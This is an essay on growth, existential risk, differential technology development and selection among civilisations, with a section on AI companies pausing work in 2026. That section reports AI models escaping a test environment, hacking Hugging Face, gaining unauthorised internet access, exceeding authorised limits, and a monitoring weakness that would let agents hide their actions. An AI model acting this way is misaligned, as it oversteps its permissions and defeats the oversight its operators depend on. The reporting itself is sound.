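Fine particles harm people close to the source, who can see the haze and complain to their own government. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world, so a country that cuts its emissions gets only a fraction of the benefit. Existential risk is similar but gives even less feedback, because nobody can measure the hazard falling from one year to the next. City air can also improve because factories move away from crowded centres, but relocation offers no protection against extinction.

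Pollution also differs from existential risk because people can clean up most of it afterwards. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues objected in 1995 that growing first and cleaning up later assumes the damage is not too irreversible. Every country in the pollution data survived its dirtiest years, but a civilisation on an existential risk Kuznets curve could destroy itself before the risk began to fall.

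### What the world spends

Few figures exist for spending on survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this probably greatly underestimates safety spending as their model defines it. The estimate leaves out much of the work that protects against both existential catastrophes and smaller disasters, as well as consumption that people forgo because of regulation.

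COVID-19 shows how large the omitted costs can be. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the pandemic. That is roughly $800 billion, or about 8,000 times Ord's figure for the whole world. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ord counted deliberate spending and Jones counted lost output. Americans also incurred most of this loss after the disease had started killing people, so it is poor evidence of what they would pay to prevent a catastrophe they had never experienced.

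Work that serves several purposes is just as hard to count. Vaccine research protects against ordinary epidemics as well as extreme ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor its most capable models at roughly 20% of that used to run them. OpenAI monitors for data theft and unauthorised access, which would hurt its business even if they posed no threat to humanity. Analysts might therefore disagree about whether to count all of that computing power as existential safety work or none of it.

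Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that the share of consumption given up for existential safety has only risen, since hardly anyone had the concept of a human-made existential catastrophe 300 years ago. A rise from zero is consistent with their theory, but it would also be consistent with spending that was far too low at every stage. The current level of spending is no better a test. The planner in their simulation would spend nothing on safety for another 25 years, so even $100 million a year is more than the model predicts.

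### AI companies under pressure

The leaders of AI companies publicly describe the technology's danger while competing to build it. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

The clearest sign that competition was crowding out safety came in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change was part of a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues'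 race model predicts similar behavior from a leader with a close rival.

In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined total of about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Spending on this scale gives the companies a strong reason to keep progress fast enough to earn the money back. It does not prove that safety lost out, because data centres can run safety research as well as commercial products.

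In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories work at the competing companies, so their account is better evidence of this pressure than a model's assumptions, though people who felt no such pressure had less reason to sign.

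### Pauses after something went wrong

Two AI companies slowed some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and said that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

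OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests.

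These decisions suggest that competitors sometimes slow down. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms hold back when the danger is large compared with the profits. But most followed a security failure or a bad test result, when a company also has to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators. OpenAI might have paused for those reasons even if it gave no weight to human survival.

The pauses were also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued in August. Together, the August and September pauses lasted 25 days. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's caution with Meta's acceleration.

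Outsiders could check only some of what the companies reported. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

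### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain as damage control. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

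In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

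UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had previously held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. If these accounts are accurate, they are the best evidence that a company will sometimes give up a commercial advantage for safety while its rivals keep going.

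Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not interrupt the products it was selling.

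Slowing down may even be profitable. UA.News cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that each new generation of models costs so much more than the last that investors would find a slower race easier to justify. A company that paused for this reason would be trying to save money rather than improve safety. But a company might also have chosen a much longer pause if it had not feared its rivals. Six weeks could therefore overstate or understate how much safety Anthropic would choose without competition.

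### Asking for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for rules that would bind every leading developer. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, his proposals include independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

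A company that wanted more safety but feared losing ground would ask for this kind of law, but so might a company that wanted to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of the second motive, saying that large labs could absorb the costs of his rules and startups could not. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, doubts this explanation because companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI regulation is public.

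Competing companies may not be legally free to agree to slow down. UA.News reports that such an agreement could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

The US government has not removed the competitive pressure. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. By early December, according to Ya Libnan, no new law or real enforcement had followed Amodei's first essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further than Amodei wants by banning superintelligent AI. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first.

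A national law would leave the rivalry between the United States and China in place. Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In Gan's illustrative model, coordination between labs added 51 months to the most dangerous stage. Anthropic has postponed pretraining by at least six weeks.

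## Changing which technologies come first

Amodei's proposals would slow AI but not other technologies, which would change the order in which technologies arrive. A general cut in research budgets would delay all of them. In 2002 Bostrom proposed that society deliberately slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he called differential technological development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that research funders, regulators and companies consider this approach alongside other ways of governing innovation.

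People can change the order in which technologies arrive by delaying dangerous ones, advancing protective ones, or advancing safer substitutes. Delay has a mixed record. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* finds that bans tend to hold when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Nuclear weapons have stayed rare because they need rare materials and expensive plants, and human cloning has stayed rare because there is little demand for it. Bans tend to fail against things that are cheap, easy to hide and in demand, such as recreational drugs.

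Some protective technologies modify the dangerous one, like the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Other protective technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm without removing the danger. A third kind replaces the dangerous technology, and solar power is the best-known example. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so early buyers helped make solar power cheap sooner.

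Changing the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if nobody can prevent a technology forever. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research nearly stops. Even if the conjecture is right, they might obtain them in a safer order. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas might never have happened.

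### When safety runs on its own clock

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that acceleration lowers risk applies only if everything relevant to safety speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen otherwise. Let the hazard rate be

δ = A × x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2)

A is again the level of technology, but x now stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as time t passes, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−1.5). This adds up to 2 over all future time, so the chance of survival is exp(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−0.5), which adds up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain. Any acceleration that raises the exponent from below 1 to above 1 likewise turns a possible catastrophe into a certain one.

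The hazard falls over time in both cases, so people living through fast growth might think they were safe. By t = 99, it has fallen to a thousandth of its starting level with slow growth and to a tenth with fast growth.

The table adds three variations on the example.

| Technology, A | Protection, x | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + t)^0.5 | (1 + t)^(−2) | 2 | 14% |
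| (1 + t)^1.5 | (1 + t)^(−2) | no limit | 0% |
| (1 + t)^1.5 | (1 + t)^(−6) | 0.29 | 75% |
| No growth | (1 + t)^(−2) | 1 | 37% |
| (1 + t)^0.5 | (1 + t)^(−3) | 0.67 | 51% |

The acceleration makes catastrophe certain if protection stays on its old schedule, but raises the chance of survival to 75% if protection speeds up to match. Stopping technology also helps here because protection keeps improving without it, although stopping is eventually fatal in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model. Improving protection faster while leaving technology alone can help too.

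So a lot depends on whether protection develops faster when the economy grows faster. Negotiating treaties, building trust between governments and training regulators may take about as long in a fast-growing economy as in a slow one. Vaccines and monitoring probably improve faster when science and wealth grow faster. Real governments fall somewhere between this example and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, who adjusts safety policy as soon as technology changes.

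### Yudkowsky and Christiano on slower growth

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about AI a decade earlier, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He treated the future as a race between friendly AI (FAI), whose goals suit humanity, and AI whose goals do not. He expected friendly AI to need a series of insights, each building on the last, which extra researchers could not speed up much. He thought unfriendly AI would benefit more from extra people and computing power. Growth supplies both, so he thought slower growth would give safety research a better chance. He was asking whether a conscientious person should avoid helping the economy grow, not proposing that anyone deliberately slow it.

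In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave a numerical example. In it, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 and gets one. Unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years in a stagnant economy, but after about 35 if the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5% a year.

In both economies, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then. Slower growth helps only by leaving more years for something else to change the balance. Yudkowsky suggested that the movement of people concerned about AI safety might do this, as it was growing faster than the economy. If safety work grew by 10% a year whatever the economy did, it would be finished in about 55 years, soon enough if the economy stagnates but too late if it grows by 5% a year. Another commenter pointed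 out that a growing economy would probably help the movement grow too. Safety work would have to grow by about 17% a year to finish first in the growing economy.

In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), Katja Grace disputed the claim about insights. If the economy grows but the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, which should help the kind of work Yudkowsky was worried about. Even if AI arrives in half the time because everyone is twice as productive, each safety researcher will have done as much work by then as they would have without the growth. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if growth brings more people and computers into AI, or speeds up most work without speeding up careful thought.

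Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that the argument required too many things to be true. He listed five, including that AI would determine most of the value of the future, that it would arrive soon, and that a theory of stable goals would make the difference between good AI and bad. He saw no case for giving any of the five more than an even chance, and put the chance that all were true below 1%. He estimated that a 1% rise in productivity for a year would make the future about 0.00002% worse through the effect Yudkowsky described, and guessed that the benefit from a lower risk of war would be several orders of magnitude larger.

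Yudkowsky replied that one can make almost anything look unlikely by breaking it into enough steps. He put the odds that the future depends on AI at 5 to 1 or better. He also said that only the direction of the effect mattered, not its size. But if the effect is as small as Christiano thought, even a slight tendency of growth to prevent wars would reverse its direction.

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) accepts that progress has made people's lives much better and will probably keep doing so for the next century or more, but he does not defend growth as a way of improving the distant future. He argues that people create most of the dangers that could permanently alter the future, so faster progress brings the dangers forward along with the solutions. If the world of 1800 had become the world of 1900 overnight, people would have had a better century, but everything afterwards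 would have happened much as it did, only 100 years sooner. Ord later made a related argument about the date of humanity's end.

Christiano concluded that the balance between creating problems and solving them matters about ten times as much as the overall speed. For example, he said that understanding how AI will develop is probably more important than making it arrive sooner. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether growth is harmful, but both cared more about whether safety research keeps up with AI than about growth.

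### The case against holding back

Other people worry that progress is too slow. Cowen and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, proposed a new discipline to study what causes economic, scientific, technological and cultural growth (Baskin, *Progress studies*). In *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, Cowen and Southwood (2019) examine the claim that innovation in Western countries has slowed. Jason Crawford, another advocate of the field, asks in *Why do we need a new philosophy of progress* why people lost faith in progress during the twentieth century. He mainly blames the world wars, which showed that technology could make war more destructive and that moral progress was not inevitable.

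Someone who wants faster progress need not want every technology sooner. They can still want vaccines to arrive before engineered viruses, so the conflict between growth and survival is mostly over delay.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, mainly argues for building technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, including better protection against disease and more secure software. He calls this approach defensive acceleration. He argues that where defence is easy, people can stay safe without giving anyone great power over them. The investor Marc Andreessen rejects any restraint on AI, arguing that slowing it would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. That argument works if AI carries little risk of killing people. Otherwise, the expected deaths from AI also matter, as they do in Bostrom's case for people now alive.

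The newsletter Faster, please! offers a more general reason to keep going, arguing that rich and technologically advanced countries do not need to foresee every danger because they have the money and knowledge to deal with problems as they arise. This is a good reason to expect them to cope with disasters they can survive, but a much weaker one for an existential catastrophe, which leaves nobody able to respond. The newsletter also assumes adequate governance, which may improve too slowly.

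### Where reordering can fail

It is hard to predict which technologies will be dangerous. Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that some dangers are easier to foresee. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than a chemical one before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Powerful quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption, so companies and government agencies are already developing codes to withstand them. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. According to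 the original version of *Differential technology development* (2022), changing priorities can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, so people can still respond after a mistaken forecast.

Many technologies are useful for both attack and defense. Sandberg thinks reordering works best when a protective technology acts directly on the danger, and less well for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects. AI is especially hard to place in a sequence. Some people want superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology because a safe superintelligence might protect humanity from other inventions, but an unsafe one could be worse than any of them. Sandberg therefore favors speeding up AI safety research relative to capabilities research, which avoids deciding whether AI as a whole should come early or late.

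When countries are rivals, delaying a dangerous technology is also much harder than building protection against it. If five countries could each develop the technology and each has a 90% chance of honouring a ban, the chance that all five will is only 59%. Protective research can succeed even if most of the world ignores it, because one willing funder may be enough. The mechanism behind the unilateralist's curse, that a single actor can go ahead alone, is helpful in this case. Protection has less of an advantage when it encourages people to take more risks, which Binder warned AI safety techniques might do.

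Selective delay can also spread to research that nobody meant to stop. Bans on recreational drugs greatly reduced scientific research on them, while criminals went on inventing new ones. Established companies also use safety arguments against competitors. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. If enough groups could stop enough technologies this way, the result would start to resemble the general stagnation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about. Speeding up protective technology mostly avoids this problem, and Sandberg expects it to attract less political resistance, except where researchers see total funding as fixed.

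### Pathogen surveillance and pathogen design

The idea applies well to biology because some protective technologies already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk from pandemics more than changing the speed of all research. Surveillance helps by detecting outbreaks while they are still small. If infections double every five days, an outbreak detected 30 days earlier will have infected about one sixty-fourth as many people.

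Suppose a tool for designing pathogens arrives in year 10 and brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Good surveillance arrives in year 20 and cuts that to 0.2%. With these invented numbers, the cumulative risk by year 50 is:

| Change | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Both technologies arrive five years sooner | 0.17 |
| Surveillance arrives five years sooner | 0.12 |
| Pathogen design arrives five years later | 0.11 |
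| Surveillance five years sooner and design five years later | 0.07 |

Bringing both technologies forward makes little difference to the risk, because society still spends ten years without protection. Delaying the dangerous technology and bringing the protective one forward shortens that period and cuts the risk by more than half.

The result depends on how well surveillance works. If it only cut the yearly risk to 0.8%, having it five years sooner would lower cumulative risk by 0.01, while delaying pathogen design by five years would still lower it by 0.05. Surveillance helps stop an outbreak only if someone acts on the warning, and if infections double every five days, a month's delay lets them grow 64-fold. It therefore works best alongside faster vaccine development, which Sandberg also recommends.

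Delaying pathogen design is harder. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests and refuse dangerous ones, but checking against a list of known pathogens may miss a new design. Benchtop machines that synthesise DNA could let people avoid these companies, so Sandberg also wants research on how to screen what the machines make.

Surveillance is also less useful to attackers than many other kinds of biological research. Testing wastewater for unfamiliar viruses reveals little about how to make one, while research on which mutations help a virus spread could help people design weapons as well as vaccines.

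## Whether competition favours civilisations that put growth first

A society that holds back a dangerous technology may fall behind one that does not. Companies and states already face this pressure over months and years. Over thousands of years, it might determine which kinds of civilisation exist, because those that put growth first could outgrow the others.

This selection argument has four premises: groups differ in how much they devote to expansion; the difference lasts for many generations; groups that devote more to expansion grow faster and gain a larger share of the total; and nothing, such as a law, a treaty or a stronger neighbour, stops them. If all four hold, growth-first groups end up dominant even if nobody wanted that outcome.

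### What a tenth of a percentage point does

Suppose two groups start out equal, and one grows continuously at 2.0% a year while the other grows at 1.9%. After t years, the faster group is larger by a factor of

exp(0.001 × t)

If one group grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than another, its size relative to the other increases by a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 years and about 22,000 after 10,000. Even if the faster group started with only 1% of the total, it would have half after about 4,600 years.

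The slower group still grows about 180-million-fold in the first thousand years. Its falling share hurts it only if the larger group can take what it has, or get to what both want before it does.

The arithmetic also holds only if the same group grows faster for the whole period, and few human institutions have kept one policy for even a thousand years. If chance determined which group grew faster each century, the leads would mostly cancel out. After 10,000 years, the larger group would typically be about 2.7 times the size of the smaller one rather than 22,000 times.

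Growth-first groups may also take more risks. If a group grows at a rate g and faces a yearly chance h of destroying itself, its expected size is proportional to exp[(g − h) × t]. Suppose many isolated civilisations put growth first, which adds 0.1 percentage points to their growth but 0.2 points to their yearly risk. After 1,000 years each survivor is 2.7 times as large as a careful civilisation, but the extra risk has destroyed 86% of them. If equal numbers of each kind started out, the growth-first civilisations are together 37% as large as the careful ones. Competition between isolated civilisations can therefore favour caution.

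Among countries that share a planet, however, selection works against recklessness only if the careful countries survive it. If a reckless country's engineered pathogen kills everyone, the careful countries die too, so their caution gives them no advantage.

### Where the exponential breaks

The gap could never grow to 22,000-fold, because well before 10,000 years had passed, both groups would hit the physical limits that Karnofsky described.

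The outcome at the limit depends on whether the groups have separate resources or share them. Suppose each group has its own territory, which can support 10⁷⁰ times its starting size. The faster group fills its territory after about 8,060 years and the slower one about 420 years later, after which they are equal in size. But if they share a single pool the size of one territory, it runs out after about 8,060 years, and the slower group ends up with about one part in 3,200 of it.

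Travel speed limits growth more tightly. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at nearly the speed of light controls a volume that grows with the cube of time, so after t years its yearly growth rate is about 3/t. That rate drops below 2% after 150 years and is 0.03% after 10,000. Spreading faster also gives a civilisation a fixed percentage lead in volume, not a compounding one. If two civilisations start far apart at the same time and one spreads 5% faster, it has about 16% more volume until they meet.

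If two civilisations start from the same place, however, the faster one reaches every new star first, so the slower one finds nothing unclaimed, even if it has good technology and plenty of patience.

### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models a race between colonists spreading through space in a wave. They send out "seeds", small spacecraft that land at "oases" such as stars and grow colonies, which then launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. Colonists differ in their values and act independently, and the process goes on long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

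If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, the colony founds N/A new ones on average. At the leading edge of the wave, this ratio has to equal 1. If it were higher, some colonists could give up some growth for speed, and their descendants would become the new leading edge.

Suppose the next oasis is always ten light years away and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One in a hundred seeds survives. A colony that grows for 30 years before launching can send 1,000 seeds and found ten new colonies, but its lineage advances only ten light years every 50 years. A colony that launches after 20 years can send only 100 seeds and found one new colony, but its lineage advances ten light years every 40 years. After 1,000 years the second lineage is 50 light years ahead, and the first finds each new oasis it reaches already occupied.

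In Hanson's model, colonists at the frontier put almost all their resources into speed, and nearly all their seeds are destroyed on the way. They also put a lot into protecting their seeds from dust and radiation. A trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

Few colonists remain far behind the frontier, and those who do hurry to catch up. The wave therefore leaves behind quiet regions full of unused resources. This would disappoint anyone who hoped, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, that settled stars would support enormous numbers of good lives.

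Hanson says that assumptions other than the model's would also be reasonable. The model's most important assumption is that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, a condition Hanson stated in the abstract he circulated in March 1998. Such rights would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson (2008) says that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they have mostly competed.

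Selection within the wave also requires many generations of colonies. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, the first launch could largely determine the outcome, and who controlled it would matter more than which strategies spread fastest afterwards.

### What competition might remove

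*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) applies the selection argument to things that make life worth living, such as humour, love, play and art. These may have evolved partly because they helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. Bostrom imagines an economy of minds that run on computers and can copy themselves easily, where these things might bring no such advantage. A group that diverted 5% of its investment to them would grow at 1.9% instead of 2.0%, and the arithmetic above would apply to it.

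In Bostrom's bleakest case, minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient specialised modules until nobody is conscious, though the economy keeps growing. Civilisation would survive in the sense that something complex and productive continued, but the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom argues that only a "singleton" could reliably prevent competition from favouring those that put growth first. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or a dominant AI. It could tax activities that serve only growth, subsidise activities that people value, or limit copying. It would also remove the competition that might otherwise replace a bad government, so a singleton with poor values could do lasting damage.

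Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) made the argument popular. He describes cases in which competitors sacrifice something they all value because anyone who refuses will lose, from arms races to fish farms that pollute their shared lake. He too hopes that a single power will end the competition, in his case a superintelligent AI with human values.

Slower-growing civilisations may be able to survive competition without a singleton. If defence is much easier than attack, they can keep their territory and way of life however large their neighbours become, even as their share of total resources shrinks. The vast distances between stars might make defence easy.

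### Whether competition rewards patience

Hanson also thinks competition might eventually greatly benefit the future. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he points out that almost all behaviour so far has been short-term, because long plans are hard to carry out. Hunting animals plan for part of a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations plan for a few years. But anyone who could plan well over centuries would have an advantage, so competition should eventually produce actors who do. Hanson expects such actors to stop tolerating avoidable existential risks.

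He calls this a "race to the top", since each country, firm or family gains by learning to plan further ahead and doesn't have to wait for the others. For example, if two equal endowments each earn 4% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a quarter of its income, the first will be about 125 times as large as the second after 500 years.

That example fits Bostrom's fear as well as Hanson's hope, because the winning fund never spends anything on what its founders valued. It also shows why patience and growth are compatible. Hanson's 1998 model includes two cases in which colonists should stay at home until local growth slows, because leaving early would waste resources that are still multiplying.

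Countries that take a long view still have an incentive to free-ride on each other's safety spending, and two patient states that fear each other may still race. Competition is also slow to select good long-term planners, because a 500-year plan can fail only once every few centuries. Hanson notes that someone can make a comfortable career out of a fifty-year plan that later fails. He suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to hold planners accountable sooner.

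Hanson is hesitant about another remedy, which is to free some organisations from human control and let them compete. He thinks this might be necessary because organisations that humans control tend to inherit human impatience. The freed organisations might have aims that people disagree with, but he fears that forbidding such independence would leave the future neglected.

Carl Shulman has argued that competition need not select for values. He imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise space at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

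The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but these would be tiny compared with the rest of the cargo. Shulman suggests that they might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which could easily matter less than a collision with a meteorite.

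The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends, and such a small handicap need not be decisive as it would be if the race went on forever. Computers can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes probes much less likely to drift from their original purpose along the way.

In reply, Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists who controlled much of the frontier, though he thought it would take great foresight and self-control. The Eudaimonians would also have to burn resources wherever that gave a real gain in speed, so some waste would remain. And if colonists then had to spend everything on defending each star, they might never get to enjoy it.

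Shulman's argument weakens the link between growth-first behaviour and growth-first values, because competition may force everyone to expand quickly for a time without preventing them from having other purposes. The argument is less reassuring about the period before colonisation, when expanding quickly means adopting dangerous technology on a shared planet.

### Civilisations that stay small

The astronomer Milan Ćirković questions whether advanced civilisations would want to expand. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading to new stars, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to use what it has more efficiently. He thinks advanced civilisations are more likely to become city-states.

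His main argument is that humans want to spread, claim territory and have many children because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and that minds that no longer reproduce biologically would not pass on these desires. People who explain human expansion by evolution should therefore expect the urge to fade. Expansion also has practical drawbacks. Signals between distant stars take years, which makes computing across star systems inefficient, and a state with large colonising forces could turn them on its own citizens.

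A city-state would not have to leave home for fuel either. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of the dead star could yield at least ten times as much.

These are reasons to think that a typical civilisation would stay small, but selection favours the exceptions that expand. If 99 civilisations in 100 stayed at home and one spread unopposed, that one would eventually hold most settled stars. Ćirković mentions a possible answer, that efficient city-states might hold back a would-be empire, but this denies the premise that expansion is unopposed.

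### Civilisations that cannot keep growing

Alternatively, civilisations that put growth first may not last. This idea comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy old enough to have produced many. A spreading civilisation might cross the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) propose in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species, because civilisations that try it use up their resources and then collapse or slow down. Our failure to detect other civilisations would then rule out only those that sustained fast growth, and slower or collapsed ones could still exist.

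The evidence for the sustainability hypothesis comes from Earth. Some societies collapsed after exhausting their resources, and the hypothesis's proponents give Easter Island as an example. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, never grew exponentially, and the growth of the world's population is slowing. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) highlights the proponents' point that the usual expectation of galactic empires rests on a single species and misreads its history as one long series of expansions. The sustainability hypothesis is also weakened by generalising from one species.

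In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković connects this proposal with his city-states, which might expand so slowly that their expansion would make no practical difference. It would have to be very slow, because a civilisation that settled stars ten light years further out every 100,000 years would still cross the galaxy in about a billion years, a tenth of the age of the disc.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) raises a more general objection. It accepts that exponential growth soon hits physical limits, but argues that limits at home do not stop a civilisation from founding colonies elsewhere. A galaxy could fill up with societies that each live sustainably. Limits on growth would explain why we have found no sign of other civilisations only if every civilisation either collapsed before launching a colony ship or chose never to launch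 one. The many collapses on Earth have not yet permanently stopped humanity's growth.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a mechanism for collapse. They start from research on cities, where output, patents, crime and total energy use grow faster than population, roughly in proportion to N^β, with β about 1.2 for some measures. The growth equation they borrow is

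dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

Here N is population, Y₀ sets how much the city produces, R is the resources needed to maintain one person and E is the resources needed to add one. When β is above 1, the population and its demand for energy would become infinite in a finite time. A real city can't reach that point, so it must either innovate to start a new growth path or decline.

The time before the next crisis is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population. With β at 1.2, a population 32 times as large has half as long to find the next innovation. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one global city, which will eventually face crises faster than it can solve them, an outcome they call burnout. The alternative is an "awakening", in which a civilisation sees where it is heading and gives up growth for stability. It would then no longer try to spread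 through space.

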